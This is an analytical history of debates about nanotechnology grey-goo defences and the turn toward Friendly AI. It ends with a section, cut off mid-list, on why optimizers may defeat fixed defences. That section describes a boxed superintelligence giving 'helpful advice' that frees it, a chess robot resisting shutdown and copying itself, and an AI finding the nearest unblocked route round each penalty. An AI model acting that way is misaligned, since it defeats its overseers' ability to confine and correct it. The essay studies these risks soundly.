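Suppose a defender takes 10 seconds to find and disable an attacker, and an attacker takes 100 seconds to copy itself. Each defender can disable ten attackers in the time it takes them to double, so a tonne of attackers requires only 100 kilograms of defenders. At 300 K, heat begins to slow the attackers when they reach 50 million tonnes, which would require five million tonnes of defenders. These amounts only stop the attacker population from growing, and shrinking it takes more.

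Freitas expects the time to destroy an attacker to be much shorter than the copying time. But the time to destroy an attacker includes the time to find it, and defenders will spend most of their time searching when attackers are rare or well disguised. If finding and disabling each attacker took 1,000 seconds, the defenders would need ten times the attackers' mass instead of a tenth. Better disguise would therefore help an attack in the same way as faster copying.

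Freitas also considers replicators that grow on something other than living matter. "Gray plankton" would feed on carbon compounds in and under the sea, which hold over ten times as much carbon as the biosphere, and would come ashore later. He calculates that they would measurably warm the water near the seabed once their total mass reached about 20,000 tonnes, by which point they would have used less than a billionth of that carbon. "Gray lichens" would live on rock and sunlight, and would need at least 2.6 years to match the mass of all living things.

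Of the scenarios, "gray dust" would leave the least time to respond. It consists of solar-powered machines that float in the air and take their carbon from it. In theory they could dim the sunlight by one percent after 1.85 days, which existing instruments could detect. About three and a half hours later, they would block the sunlight completely. After that the machines would shade one another, so their numbers would grow at a steady rate instead of doubling, and they would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air.

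For cleanup, Freitas proposes non-replicating flying machines that drag very fine nets through the atmosphere. A million sites around the world would each launch 88 kilograms of them, and one sweep would take about 24 hours. Because that is much longer than three and a half hours, the launch sites would have to be ready long before any attack. Freitas also hopes for dust monitors that could detect the replicators much earlier.

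He considers deliberate destruction, which he calls malicious ecophagy, the hardest case. The machines first multiply near their target as stealthily as possible, and when there are enough of them, they stop copying themselves and only destroy. The attackers then no longer have to divide their effort between copying and fighting, and they are destroying things instead of building them, so the defenders' only remaining advantage is preparation. To choose when to switch, the attack's designer would need some idea of what the defenders could detect.

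Freitas proposes catching the machines in the first phase, and he calculates how much surveillance that would take. The world's plants, animals and other organisms apart from bacteria contain about 3 × 10²⁶ cells. To visit each cell about once a year, monitoring machines would have to examine 10¹⁹ cells per second. At 100 seconds per cell, that would take about 10²¹ monitoring machines. If each were a thousandth of a millimetre across, they would all fit into a cube about ten metres on a side. They would use about 10 gigawatts, roughly 0.1 percent of the power that people generated at the time.

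With that many monitors, one would find a milligram of attackers in a large redwood tree within about a tenth of a second. The calculation excludes bacteria, which Freitas assumes make up about half of all living matter, so machines that stayed among soil bacteria would need a separate search. He recommends simpler measures for the near future, including satellites that watch the Earth's whole surface for unexplained hot spots.

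He concludes that every scenario he examined appears to leave time for early detection and an effective defence. He recommends an immediate international moratorium on building artificial machines that forage and copy themselves, but would exempt computer simulations because defenders need them. He also proposes a long-term research programme to study possible attacks and countermeasures, including ways for defensive machines to tell friend from foe.

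### Finney's objections

On 13 May 2000 the programmer Hal Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, praised the paper for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had mostly lacked them, but disagreed with Freitas's conclusions about strategy.

Finney thinks the 20-month figure makes no sense. It applies only if the machines stay cool enough to escape climate measurements until they have eaten everything. He points out that people would notice the loss of New York even if the global temperature had hardly changed. Freitas's basic argument still holds, since slow machines give people time to notice them and fast machines give off more heat. But the warning could be shorter than 20 months, because a designer who did not mind being discovered late in the attack could let the machines run faster and hotter.

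Finney next objects to Freitas's assumption about efficiency. Freitas took 100 MJ per kilogram from an estimate by Drexler for systems in which "low energy dissipation is not a primary design objective". Finney replies that anyone who wanted to hide the machines from heat sensors would make low dissipation an important objective. At 10 MJ per kilogram, the seven months would fall to about three weeks.

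Finney calls 10 MJ per kilogram modestly better than plants, for which Freitas gives 38 MJ per kilogram of carbon. Living matter is only about 23 percent carbon, so the plant figure is about 9 MJ per kilogram of living matter, and Finney is assuming machines about as efficient as a plant. The comparison is rough, since plants make wood and leaves rather than diamond. Freitas may also be right that a machine able to digest everything would need wasteful chemistry. Nobody has built such a machine, so neither his figure for machines nor Finney's has been tested by experiment.

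Finney overstates the speed when he warns that, with Drexler's best theoretical efficiency, everything could be over in minutes, perhaps in as little as 76 seconds. The 76 seconds is Freitas's figure for machines that copy themselves every second and face no heat limit, and Freitas thinks a one-second copying time is probably unachievable. Even at 0.1 MJ per kilogram, the last round of copying would take about 1,000 seconds if the machines were to avoid boiling the material they consume.

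Finney also worries about the shield itself. Freitas treats detection as the difficult part and assumes an effective response will follow, whereas most people who had discussed grey goo thought defence was difficult. The monitors would have to enter every plant and animal cell on Earth, recognise hostile machines and destroy them without harming anything else. Finney thinks this would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, yet the attackers in Freitas's paper are less efficient than green plants. If attackers could exist long before such a shield, the relevant contest is between early attackers and early defences, which Freitas discusses much less.

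By physical law, any machine that releases more heat than the Earth can radiate will warm the planet, whoever built it. The figures of 100 MJ and 300 K, the single release site and the sulphur-rich parts are guesses about what a designer will choose. Typical values might be a reasonable guide to a machine that came about by accident, but if somebody has designed one to get past a particular defence, defenders have to plan for the worst values that the attacker could achieve. In the table above, that means moving from the seven-month figure towards the bottom right-hand corner. How far to move depends on the attacker's skill.

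The person who releases the machine may have much less skill than the person who designed it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints an assessment by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which sees almost no military or commercial value in grey goo but thinks blackmailers or irresponsible hobbyists might use it. The centre compares these hobbyists to "script kiddies", who spread computer viruses they could not have written. A defence therefore has to withstand the best design in circulation, even when amateurs are the ones using that design.

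### The danger of the shield itself

Joy did not believe that a shield would arrive in time. His essay, quoted in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* (Hughes, 2007), describes these technologies as "too powerful to be shielded against in the time frame of interest". He instead proposed relinquishment, in which people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit their pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. After reading Freitas's paper, he added that a nanotechnological shield seemed "so outlandishly dangerous that I can't imagine we would attempt to deploy it".

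Freitas's numbers show why somebody might think so. If the monitors examined 10¹⁹ cells per second and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand trillion, they would still raise 10,000 false alarms every second. Freitas wants detection to trigger a massive and immediate response, so a false alarm could do far more damage than the loss of one cell, which does an organism no harm. A flaw shared by every monitor would be worse still, because they might all attack the same healthy tissue at once, as in an autoimmune disease. Whoever controlled the system would also have machines inside every human body that could inspect and destroy its cells.

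Animals run a similar risk with their immune systems, which sometimes attack the body but are essential to survival. This is a good reason not to reject a shield merely because it could go wrong, although a fault in a planetary shield could affect every living thing at once.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied to Joy's essay in October, arguing that the new technologies were inevitable and that people should rely on ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Freitas and Merkle make a related argument in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. They expect any attempt to block research into molecular nanotechnology to fail, and to hold back responsible groups more than others, leaving no effective defence against attackers. They quote the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who thinks Britain's 1875 ban on private experiments with explosives and rocketry is why German missiles later fell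 on London, rather than British missiles on Germany.

These replies concern the dangers of having no shield, but do not show that a shield would be safe, which was the point of Joy's remark. Both sides could be right, and people would then have to choose between two serious risks. Freitas and Merkle note that by late 2003 Joy wanted to do whatever was possible "to give the good guys a head start". They present this as an admission, but someone could want a head start for responsible researchers without wanting 10²¹ machines in the world's cells.

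Both sides also supported some bans. Freitas had called for a moratorium on foraging replicators, and he and Merkle wanted to outlaw the most dangerous machines while allowing safer kinds of molecular manufacturing. Joy would have given up much more. Hughes, who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, shares Joy's fears but thinks relinquishment is impossible. His main evidence is arms control. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, and the treaty had no means of inspection or enforcement. Hughes wants international agencies with the power to inspect laboratories and punish violations, while defensive research continues.

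By 2006 Freitas had combined most of these ideas. Designers would make replicators inherently safe, for example by using broadcast instructions and artificial nutrients. Governments would ban all other kinds, and monitoring and defensive machines would deal with anyone who broke the law. He expected existing defences against harmful organisms to have mechanical equivalents that worked at least as well.

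Freitas compares the response to an accident with firefighting. A household extinguisher deals with a burning pan, sprinklers protect a hotel, and fleets of aircraft attack a forest fire. The comparison suits a mindless replicator, since fire also spreads by consuming whatever is near it. He notes that the same equipment works against arson. But an arsonist who knows the building can disable the sprinklers before lighting the fire, so defenders against deliberate attacks must protect the equipment as well as the building.

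### Whether defenders must replicate

A shield of self-replicating machines could run out of control in the same way as grey goo, so Freitas wanted defenders that ideally could not replicate at all. Kurzweil disagreed. In a 2005 conversation described in *On the need for self-replicating nanotech assemblers* (Templeton, 2005), he told Brad Templeton that the move away from self-replicating machines was largely political. He thought people would still need them to fight hostile replicators.

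The case for replicating defenders is that a fixed stock of machines might run out while the attackers kept doubling. Templeton, who was working with the Foresight Institute, replies that a factory could build defenders faster than they could copy themselves. In his example, a defensive machine's working parts take half an hour to build and its copying parts take another half hour. A single self-copying defender would need 30 doublings, or 30 hours, to become a billion. A factory that already had a billion tiny construction devices could build a billion simpler defenders in the first half hour. He compares the factory to bone marrow, which makes red blood cells that cannot copy themselves.

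This works well if the defenders notice the attack early. But suppose the attackers double every hour and nobody notices them for 50 hours. There are then about 10¹⁵ of them, and a billion new defenders every half hour will be far too few. Templeton answers that the factory can expand in an emergency by building more construction devices, which can double faster than whole self-copying machines because they share one control system. If the devices doubled every half hour, they would match the attackers' numbers after about 20 hours, at about 10²¹ each. The factory would also need enough raw material for all those devices, and it would still have to build the defenders and send them to the attackers.

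So defenders probably do not have to replicate, provided that people build large factories in advance and spread them widely. This removes the danger that the shield will multiply out of control, but not the danger that it will attack the wrong target or that malicious people will gain control of it. Templeton sees another advantage in factories, which would be large enough to use radio. When one defender found a better way to fight, every factory could adopt it immediately. But an attacker who learned to send false instructions over the radio link could redirect every factory just as quickly.

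## From fear of nanotechnology to Friendly AI, 1997 to 2003

Some of the people who later worked on making AI benevolent had first argued on the Extropians mailing list about how to survive nanotechnology. The list was for people who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. *An extropian festival* (2026), in the magazine Mindplex, names Yudkowsky and the Swedish researcher Anders Sandberg among the list's most influential members in the late 1990s. Their posts show that Yudkowsky first lost faith in active shields, then hoped that AI would arrive before nanotechnology, and only after that treated the AI's goals as something to engineer.

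### Designed attackers and designed defences

In *Hanson antiproliferation method?*, posted to the list on 18 August, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) asked how to deal with the spread of weapons of mass destruction. He feared that early nanotechnology might let somebody kill all intelligent life on Earth before anyone had settled in space. Sandberg suggested several active shields, each slightly different from everybody else's. Bostrom then asked if anybody had studied whether such shields would work. Drexler had told him that a stable situation was possible, but Bostrom worried that there might be no survivable way to reach it.

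Sandberg answered on 21 August that immune systems, the example Drexler had used, do a fairly good job against natural "goo", though they use a lot of energy. He concluded that active shields were feasible but unlikely to be perfect.

Bostrom replied the same day by asking what would happen if the parasites were "designed instead of evolved". A designer, unlike evolution, can change many parts of an attacker at once. But Bostrom also suggested that the defence would be designed too, which might cancel the attacker's advantage.

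Whether it does depends partly on what the attacker knows. Sandberg pointed out that somebody who knows a defence can design an attack on it, and compared this to the AIDS virus, which makes use of the immune system. He wanted to design defences and then let them evolve, so that each would be unique. Bostrom thought designers could make defences unpredictable more quickly by changing the design often or adding random elements. Natural evolution might even help an enemy who knew which variants it would favour, because he could predict its results.

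On 23 August Sandberg gave the example of a badly programmed dishwashing machine that escapes and turns all organic life into copies of itself. Many people would die, but others would shut themselves in underground bases and design a predator to destroy it. He expected them to succeed because people who share ideas can find solutions faster than evolution can. Bostrom replied that the worst case was a machine that somebody had built to eliminate all life. Its designer might have programmed it to pile explosives on top of the bases. This machine may be no more intelligent than the dishwasher, but the defenders are no longer the only ones thinking, because its designer has thought about the shelters before releasing it.

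Yudkowsky, then a teenager, believed that design would help attackers more than defenders. He argued on 25 August that the human immune system is far more sophisticated than any virus, yet people still catch colds. He said the immune system would lose almost at once to a virus as sophisticated as itself, because "it is easier to destroy than create". He thought the average educated person could eventually break any artificial immune system that somebody designed. Bostrom agreed, and both concluded that a single group should control nanotechnology if a first strike was likely enough to succeed.

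Sandberg complained that Yudkowsky repeated his claim about destruction "as a mantra" without giving numbers. Yudkowsky had assumed that nanotechnology must be at least as destructive as nuclear weapons, since tiny machines could build a nuclear weapon. Sandberg estimated that the machines would have to process about 7,000 tonnes of ordinary rock to collect the uranium. He had mistakenly used 0.72 instead of 0.72 percent in his calculation. The correct result is about 700,000 tonnes, which makes his point stronger than he realised. He thought an artificial plague was a more realistic worry.

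Sandberg also sketched an immune system and invited the list to find the obvious flaws. A diamond skin would surround a person, a factory or a city, and inner walls would divide it into compartments. Patrolling devices would compare the markings on each part with a secret list of permitted markings, and would sometimes dismantle a part to inspect it. Other devices would watch for unusual activity. The system would destroy or expel an infected compartment. Assemblers deep inside would make the patrolling devices, which could not copy themselves.

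The design's main weakness was to attacks from outside the body. Bostrom wrote on 4 September that it could not cope with an enemy who made huge quantities of explosive nearby. He concluded that immune systems would have to cover almost the whole globe, so that hostile machines could not gain a large foothold anywhere. He compared the contest to a battle between an island and the sea, which the sea would win if both had the same technology. Yudkowsky added that a personal immune system could defeat a few invading spores, because the spores would then be the island, but could not hold out in a world full of hostile machines.

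Bostrom presented these conclusions as a near consensus, but others disagreed. Sandberg denied that an immune system had to be global. A member who signed as The Low Golden Willow (1997) doubted that Drexler's machines had to be possible, and pointed out that no global immune system protects the world against flesh-eating bacteria. The bacteria comparison is fair for evolved attackers, though not for designed ones. Bostrom's revised list also included the claim that accidental grey goo was a "relatively mild danger compared to attack goo". In 1997, at least Bostrom and Yudkowsky already considered the main threat to be a person who used replicators as weapons.

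### Racing the nanotechnologists

In late 1998 Yudkowsky said he wanted AI quickly "primarily to beat the nanotechnologists." He expected grey goo within a few years of 2000. He thought that slowing down Zyvex, a company that hoped to build assemblers, would only let somebody like Saddam Hussein build them first.

Billy Brown (1998), another member of the list, quoted this on 7 December and replied that he had never found grey goo plausible. He argued that even a fairly specialised assembler would have more components than a space shuttle, and people would have to design them all. He expected progress in "baby steps", with no group ever far ahead of the others. Nobody has built an assembler since, so nothing has contradicted him. But his argument depends on design remaining slow, and it would fail if an AI could design much faster than people.

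In *Major Technologies*, dated 5 January, Yudkowsky (1999) called a seed AI, an AI that could improve its own design, humanity's best hope. He thought the most probable causes of extinction were grey goo and a nuclear war provoked by a nanotechnology threat. He expected the matter to be settled by 2025, or by 2040 at the latest. As strict precautions for nanotechnology laboratories, he suggested that researchers work in groups of three and take the best available lie-detector tests, and that the equipment ideally be on the Moon beside a nuclear weapon.

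Brown answered that the Foresight Institute had thought carefully about grey goo. Yudkowsky replied that active shields were "a pipe dream". He allowed that they might stop malfunctioning assemblers, but thought military replicators would always defeat them. He also thought the threat of retaliation would not prevent war, because nanotechnology would be more destructive than nuclear weapons, easier to develop unnoticed and better suited to a surprise attack. A few days later, he complained that nobody had proposed a shield that could withstand a nuclear explosion, and that when he had raised this before, somebody had told him the objection was not fair.

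His best-known forecast dates from March 1999. A member called den Otter (1999) quoted it in a reply on 25 March. Yudkowsky gave humanity "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less", and offered these dates:

| Event | Earliest date | Most realistic date |
|---|---|---|
| A seed AI becomes superintelligent | 2006 | 2020 |
| War with nanotechnology | 2003 | Before 2015 |

The 30 percent is Yudkowsky's estimate of humanity's overall chance of survival, so the other 70 percent includes the risk that AI kills everybody as well as the risk from nanotechnology. In the same week, Brown (1999) quoted him as calling how superintelligent beings would treat people "a fifty-fifty coinflip". Yudkowsky still wanted to take that chance, because he thought it was ten times as large as the chance of all other happy outcomes combined.

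Den Otter made an objection that many people concerned about AI would make later. He thought Yudkowsky overestimated nanotechnology, which was "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people", and underestimated beings of far greater intelligence. Den Otter wanted to escape to Mars and delay superintelligence until he could become superintelligent himself. Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence might be benevolent, whereas there was no chance of "the goo deciding not to eat you". He concluded that people should create a superintelligent AI as fast as possible, almost regardless of how likely it was to be hostile.

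The answer works against grey goo, which cannot decide anything, but less well against a war, since the people fighting it can decide to stop. By November 1999, Yudkowsky feared war. He wrote that he was not worried about grey goo, because any "half-sane designer" could prevent it. But he had been reading about the two world wars and become convinced that people would build nanotechnological weapons and use them.

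In October 1999, Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of surviving the creation of a superintelligence between 10 and 60 percent, and admitted he might be missing something. He thought that if people could create benevolent superintelligences, it would be because nothing stood in the way, "not because we mounted a heroic effort". If that was right, there was little for an engineer to do about an AI's goals. By January 2001 he thought he knew how to build a Friendly AI, and he set out a design in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He now treated an AI's benevolence as something for its makers to work on, though he was still hurrying because of nanotechnology.

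### Two risks or one

Yudkowsky stated that reason most clearly in January 2001, in an exchange with John Robert Marlow, a journalist and novelist. On 11 January he wrote that if nanotechnology came first, humanity would face two risks, because "A successful active shield can't build a Friendly AI." If AI came first, humanity would face only one, because a Friendly AI could help deal with nanotechnology. As premises and a conclusion, the argument is:

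1. People will eventually build both nanotechnology and an AI more intelligent than themselves.
2. If the AI is friendly, it can get humanity through the dangers of nanotechnology.
3. Surviving nanotechnology does not make an AI any more likely to be friendly.
4. So if nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both dangers separately, and if AI comes first it has to survive only the danger from AI.
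5. It is therefore better for AI to come first.

Two days later, Yudkowsky added that people could not avoid the problem by stopping AI research. He believed that the world's networked computers already had enough power to run an AI, so people would have to return the whole world to an earlier level of technology and keep it there forever. Two of his other claims strengthen the case for developing AI before nanotechnology. He said that attackers had held the advantage since the invention of the intercontinental missile, and that nanotechnology would increase it. He also said that nanotechnology would provide computers with thousands or millions of times the power of a human brain, which would let people create AI by brute force, without understanding what they were making.

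A little algebra makes it easier to see what these claims contribute. Let *n* be the chance that humanity survives nanotechnology if it comes first. Let *f*₁ be the chance that the first superintelligent AI is friendly if people build it before nanotechnology, and *f*₂ the chance if they build it afterwards. Humanity's chance of survival is then *f*₁ if AI comes first and *n* × *f*₂ if nanotechnology comes first, so AI first is better whenever

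*f*₁ > *n* × *f*₂.

If the AI is equally likely to be friendly in both cases, this is true for any *n* below 1, even when the chance of friendliness is only one percent. That is why Yudkowsky could recommend building AI first in 1999 while thinking it might well kill everybody.

But if AI comes later, people might have time to learn how to make it friendly. Suppose an early AI has a 20 percent chance of being friendly, a later one has a 50 percent chance, and humanity has a 50 percent chance of surviving nanotechnology. Humanity then has a 20 percent chance of survival if AI comes first and a 25 percent chance if nanotechnology comes first, so waiting is better. Yudkowsky's two additional claims rule out this kind of case. If attackers nearly always win, the chance of surviving nanotechnology is close to zero. If nanocomputers let careless people build AI, a later AI is less likely to be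 friendly than an early one.

He took the first claim almost to its limit. He wrote that every way he could imagine nanotechnology developing ended "in a short war", and he calculated humanity's chance of survival as

P(AI comes first) × P(Friendly AI is possible) × P(the first group to build AI makes it friendly).

There is no term for surviving nanotechnology without AI, because he had set that chance to zero. This claim is much stronger than the two-risks argument, which allows for a successful shield, and he gave no calculation to support it. Freitas had concluded nine months earlier that defenders could detect and stop each attack he examined. Finney had good reasons to doubt this, but they do not establish that every shield would fail.

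The formula also makes everything depend on someone solving Friendly AI before nanotechnology arrives. Yudkowsky accepted this, and wrote that if Friendly AI was impossible, humanity would not survive anyway. But Friendly AI could be possible and still take fifty years longer to work out than ordinary AI. In that case, a race to build AI first would probably produce an unfriendly one, and a shield that held for those fifty years would be extremely valuable even though it could not build a Friendly AI.

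His claim about attackers also creates a problem for the second premise. If attack always beats defence, a Friendly AI could not protect people just by building a better shield. It would have to stop anyone else from making the weapons. In 1997 Yudkowsky had thought that a single entity or small group would have to control nanotechnology, and had worried that it might not be benevolent. A Friendly AI could take that role, and its designers would at least have a chance to choose its motives.

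Yudkowsky claims here that an active shield does not help anyone build a Friendly AI, which could be true even if the shield stopped every attacker. He is not arguing that a hostile AI would defeat the shield. Other arguments led him to the view that optimizers get around defences. In the same January 2001 post he wrote that "AI is much less risky than nanotechnology". He turned to AI because he saw it as the only way to survive nanotechnology, not because he thought it was the greater threat.

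### Marlow's objection

Marlow did not think it wise to create something more intelligent than people and then give it all the weapons. Yudkowsky replied that it was wiser than giving them to a human, since "We *know* what humans do with weapons." He thought Marlow was imagining an AI with human motives, like a villain on television. He argued that people abuse power because their ancestors evolved to win power struggles. An AI would have no such history, so its trustworthiness would not depend on how much power it had.

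This deals with only one reason for distrust. An AI without love of power might still harm people because of a mistake in its goals, and the more power it had, the more harm the mistake could do. If the AI controlled all the weapons, people might be unable to correct the mistake. Human rulers at least grow old, need other people's help and have rivals. Yudkowsky could reply that a world with nanotechnological weapons and no AI was more dangerous still, but that reply depends on his claim that a war was practically certain.

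Marlow also objected to the comparison of risks. He called nanotechnology "by far the biggest risk I can see", and thought that an AI more intelligent than people might be a close second. He nevertheless favoured nanotechnology because it offered almost unlimited benefits, while he expected only disaster from AI. Yudkowsky answered that the relative size of the risks did not matter, only that a Friendly AI would help with nanotechnology but not the other way round. But if Marlow was right that AI meant certain disaster, then *f*₁ was zero, and building AI first could not save anybody. The two men disagreed mainly about whether anybody could build a Friendly AI, which the argument about which technology to build first cannot settle.

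Marlow (2004) later tried to design a defence that did not rely on a superior mind. In *The Superswarm Option*, he called Drexler's active shields "seemingly suicidal" because he took them to require an infallible non-human intelligence in charge of terrible weapons. His "superswarm" would consist of tiny machines throughout the air, the oceans and the ground, each following fairly simple programs. Each machine would constantly signal that all was well. If the signal in some area weakened or stopped, the surrounding machines would attack whatever was there, copying themselves as they did so. Jamming the signal would trigger the attack instead of preventing it.

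The swarm would have no central command for an enemy to capture, and its healthy parts could destroy any part that went wrong. Marlow thought such a swarm would be incapable of deliberate hostility. He recognised that an attacker might still imitate the signal, and hoped encryption would prevent this. He also admitted that nothing could stop the swarm if it went wrong on a large scale. His design removed the danger of a hostile mind but relied on a planet-wide population of replicators, the danger Freitas had hoped to avoid by using defenders that could not copy themselves.

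### Bostrom's version

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, brought both dangers into the academic literature. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth, or to permanently and drastically limit its potential. He lists possible sudden extinctions in rough order of probability and puts the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. A badly programmed superintelligence is fourth, behind nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation that people may be living in. Accidental grey goo is sixth. Bostrom offered the order as a starting point for discussion, but it agrees with his 1997 view that attacks were a greater danger than accidents, and with Yudkowsky's 2001 view that nanotechnology was a greater danger than AI.

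Like Drexler, Bostrom expects a period in which destructive replicators exist before there is a global defence against them. In his example of a badly programmed superintelligence, someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing that person in the process.

Bostrom then argues that it would be better for superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology. People will have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, whatever they do, but an early superintelligence could reduce many other risks. It would speed up work on nanotechnology and so shorten the time between dangerous replicators and adequate defences. Getting nanotechnology first "would do little to diminish the risks of superintelligence". Bostrom's superintelligence has a more specific role than Yudkowsky's Friendly AI, since it helps people finish active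 shields sooner. His argument therefore keeps a role for those shields and does not assume that attackers always win.

Bostrom's paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) repeats the argument and concludes that building superintelligence soon, but with great care, would minimize the overall risk to people. It also contains the paperclip example, in which the AI has its goal only because a well-meaning team made a serious mistake. Bostrom therefore thinks it essential to give the first superintelligence a benevolent highest goal. He expects an AI with such a goal to keep it, because giving it up would make the goal less likely to be achieved.

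The two recommendations conflict because care takes time. Bostrom addresses this in *Superintelligence* (2014). He repeats that superintelligence would reduce the dangers of nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would not reduce those of superintelligence, and that this could be a reason to hurry even if superintelligence were the most dangerous technology of all. But he adds that the argument assumes superintelligence is equally risky whenever people build it. He thinks the risk would probably fall over several decades as researchers learned how to control such a system, so it might be better to wait, despite the chance of another catastrophe in the meantime.

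## The argument that an optimizer gets round any fixed defence

The argument is that a defence that never changes will fail against an AI much more capable than the people trying to stop it, because the AI can search for any gaps they have left. Yudkowsky and Bostrom's case for building AI before nanotechnology is separate, and did not depend on showing that an AI could defeat a shield.

Drexler had said something similar in 1986 about walls and human enemies. Over the next two decades other writers applied the reasoning to machines.

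### Guards who think more slowly

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argues that confining superhuman machines is "intrinsically impractical". By Vinge's account, Drexler believed that people could keep such machines within rules or physical walls and examine their results before using them. Vinge asks readers to imagine being shut in their own houses, with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. Within a few years of their own time, he writes, the readers could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

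At that speed, ten years of thinking would take about five minutes of the masters' time. Vinge gives the prisoner an advantage as large as the one Drexler had given the defenders.

However fast the prisoner thinks, it must still wait for the masters to reply. If a master takes one minute to answer a question, the prisoner experiences a wait of almost two years, and gets only about five replies in ten years. But if the masters ran the machine for three weeks, they could exchange some 30,000 such messages with it. They would have a reason to do so, because they built the machine for its advice. Closing the data link would mean giving up that advice, and any advice they follow has effects outside the walls.

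Vinge doubted that speed alone would make a mind fully superhuman. He asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight. A very fast human mind might likewise go over the same few ideas again and again. Vinge admitted that it is hard to say what a mind both faster and better would be like.

He also considers building rules into the machine's mind, like the laws that govern robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. He thinks rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than one without them, and competition would favour the more dangerous kind. In that case people would remove the defence themselves, and the machine would not have to find a way round it.

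### Knowing the result but not the moves

Vinge does not say what advice would set the prisoner free. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) explains how someone could be confident of such a result without knowing the steps. He cannot predict the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, because that would require playing as well as Kasparov. But he can predict that Kasparov will beat a lesser grandmaster. Likewise, a visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport may not be able to predict any of the turns but can still be sure of arriving.

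One reader objected that people can also predict that a pinball will end up in the bottom hole, although nobody can calculate its path. But a pinball differs from an optimizer in how it responds to an obstacle. The ball comes to rest on a cover placed over the hole, while a driver who finds one road closed takes another. A second reader similarly noted that water does not flow uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later.

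A third reader brought up the thermostat, which keeps a room at 20 °C although nobody can predict when it will switch the heating on. It can make up for cold weather or a room full of people. But it has only one way to warm the room, and if the boiler breaks down it goes on sending the same useless signal. The important thing for a defender is how many ways a system has to reach the same result.

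Yudkowsky can be confident that Kasparov will win because Kasparov has a long record of winning, but there is no such record for contests between superintelligent machines and their guards. The chess example shows that this kind of prediction can be reasonable, though confidence in any particular case has to come from other evidence.

In two more essays, *Optimization* (2008) and *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposes a measure of how strongly a system steers events:

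power in bits = log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved).

"Good" here means good by the system's own ranking. If a lock has a million codes and only one opens it, a system that opens the lock has exerted about 20 bits of optimization power. If one code in a hundred works, the figure is less than seven bits.

Readers pointed out that this measure leaves out the number of trials and the resources a system uses. Someone who opens the lock by trying every code scores the same 20 bits as someone who works out the code and enters it once. Yudkowsky answers by dividing optimization power by the resources used, so that intelligence means efficient optimization. The number of visible trials matters even more to a guard, who has plenty of time to stop someone trying every code but almost none to stop someone who enters the right one first time.

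### Why a chess robot might resist

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argues that many ordinary goals would give a machine a reason to use its abilities against its makers. "Without special precautions", he writes, even a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

Omohundro deliberately chose a machine that sounds harmless. In the talk version, Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he recalls that the previous speaker, Ron Arkin, had discussed the ethics of military robots and suggested that some listeners might prefer to hear about chess machines. Omohundro replies that even those could do harm. If a chess robot's goal is to win as many games as possible, it will win fewer if somebody switches it off, so an action that keeps it running scores higher than one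 that doesn't, even if the robot neither hates people nor loves life.

Ordinary chess programs do not resist being switched off. They compare only chess moves, and their model of the board does not include the off switch. Being on tomorrow also does not help a program find the best move in the present position. Omohundro's reasoning applies to a system whose goal depends on what happens in the world over time, whose model of the world includes the fact that people can switch it off, and which can act to prevent them. His phrase "without special precautions" leaves open whether designers could build such a system so that it did not resist.

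### Blocking one route at a time

Yudkowsky uses the phrase "nearest unblocked strategy" for what may happen when designers forbid bad behaviour one kind at a time. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out the rubbish. When its programmers give it more computing power, it starts planning to give people heroin. They notice in time and add a 100-point penalty to its score for giving people heroin.

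The AI moves on to cocaine, and then to research on a new drug that is not on the forbidden list. The programmers forbid it to administer any such drug by force, so it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay people to do it, and then to advertise voluntary heroin use. After each correction the AI is helpful again for a while, and the problem seems solved. Eventually it becomes too capable for the programmers to change it against its will. It then finds that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates.

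Each new plan resembles the last because the programmers have changed the penalties but not the goal. Whatever made heroin score highly also makes its closest substitutes score highly. Arbital compares this to businesses that respond to a new law by switching to something almost identical that is barely legal.

Arbital argues that an instruction like "make people happy, but not in some horrible way" is more complicated than it sounds, because a single word can stand for something very complicated. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of molecules that poison people has no simple chemical boundary, so a list of forbidden molecules would always leave some out. People may feel that the AI is being perverse because the instruction sounds simple to them.

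Arbital lists three conditions under which the problem recurs. The system must be searching for whatever achieves its goal, the range of possible actions must be too complicated for people to check, and people must be unable to specify exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses does not meet the second condition, because a designer can forbid the centre square and check that none of the other eight serves the same purpose. Chess does not meet the third. People cannot list all the good moves, but they can state exactly what counts as winning, so a strong program does not need endless corrections.

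One reader replied that the argument was a good reason not to build a system that maximizes something subject to a list of exceptions, a design that "looks totally doomed". The reader added that competent designers would be trying something else. Yudkowsky thought other designs might also search a large range of actions for the one with the highest score. If they do not, the problem affects only one bad way of building AI.

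### The premises

The argument can be stated more exactly. Let *A* be the actions available to a system and *D* the ones a defence removes. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* describes the other ingredients, which are beliefs about what each action will lead to and preferences among the results. Together they give each action an expected score. The system then takes

the action in *A* that is not in *D* and has the highest expected score.

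The defence works if that action is harmless. The claim that it will fail depends on five premises:

1. Some harmful action has a higher expected score than any harmless one.
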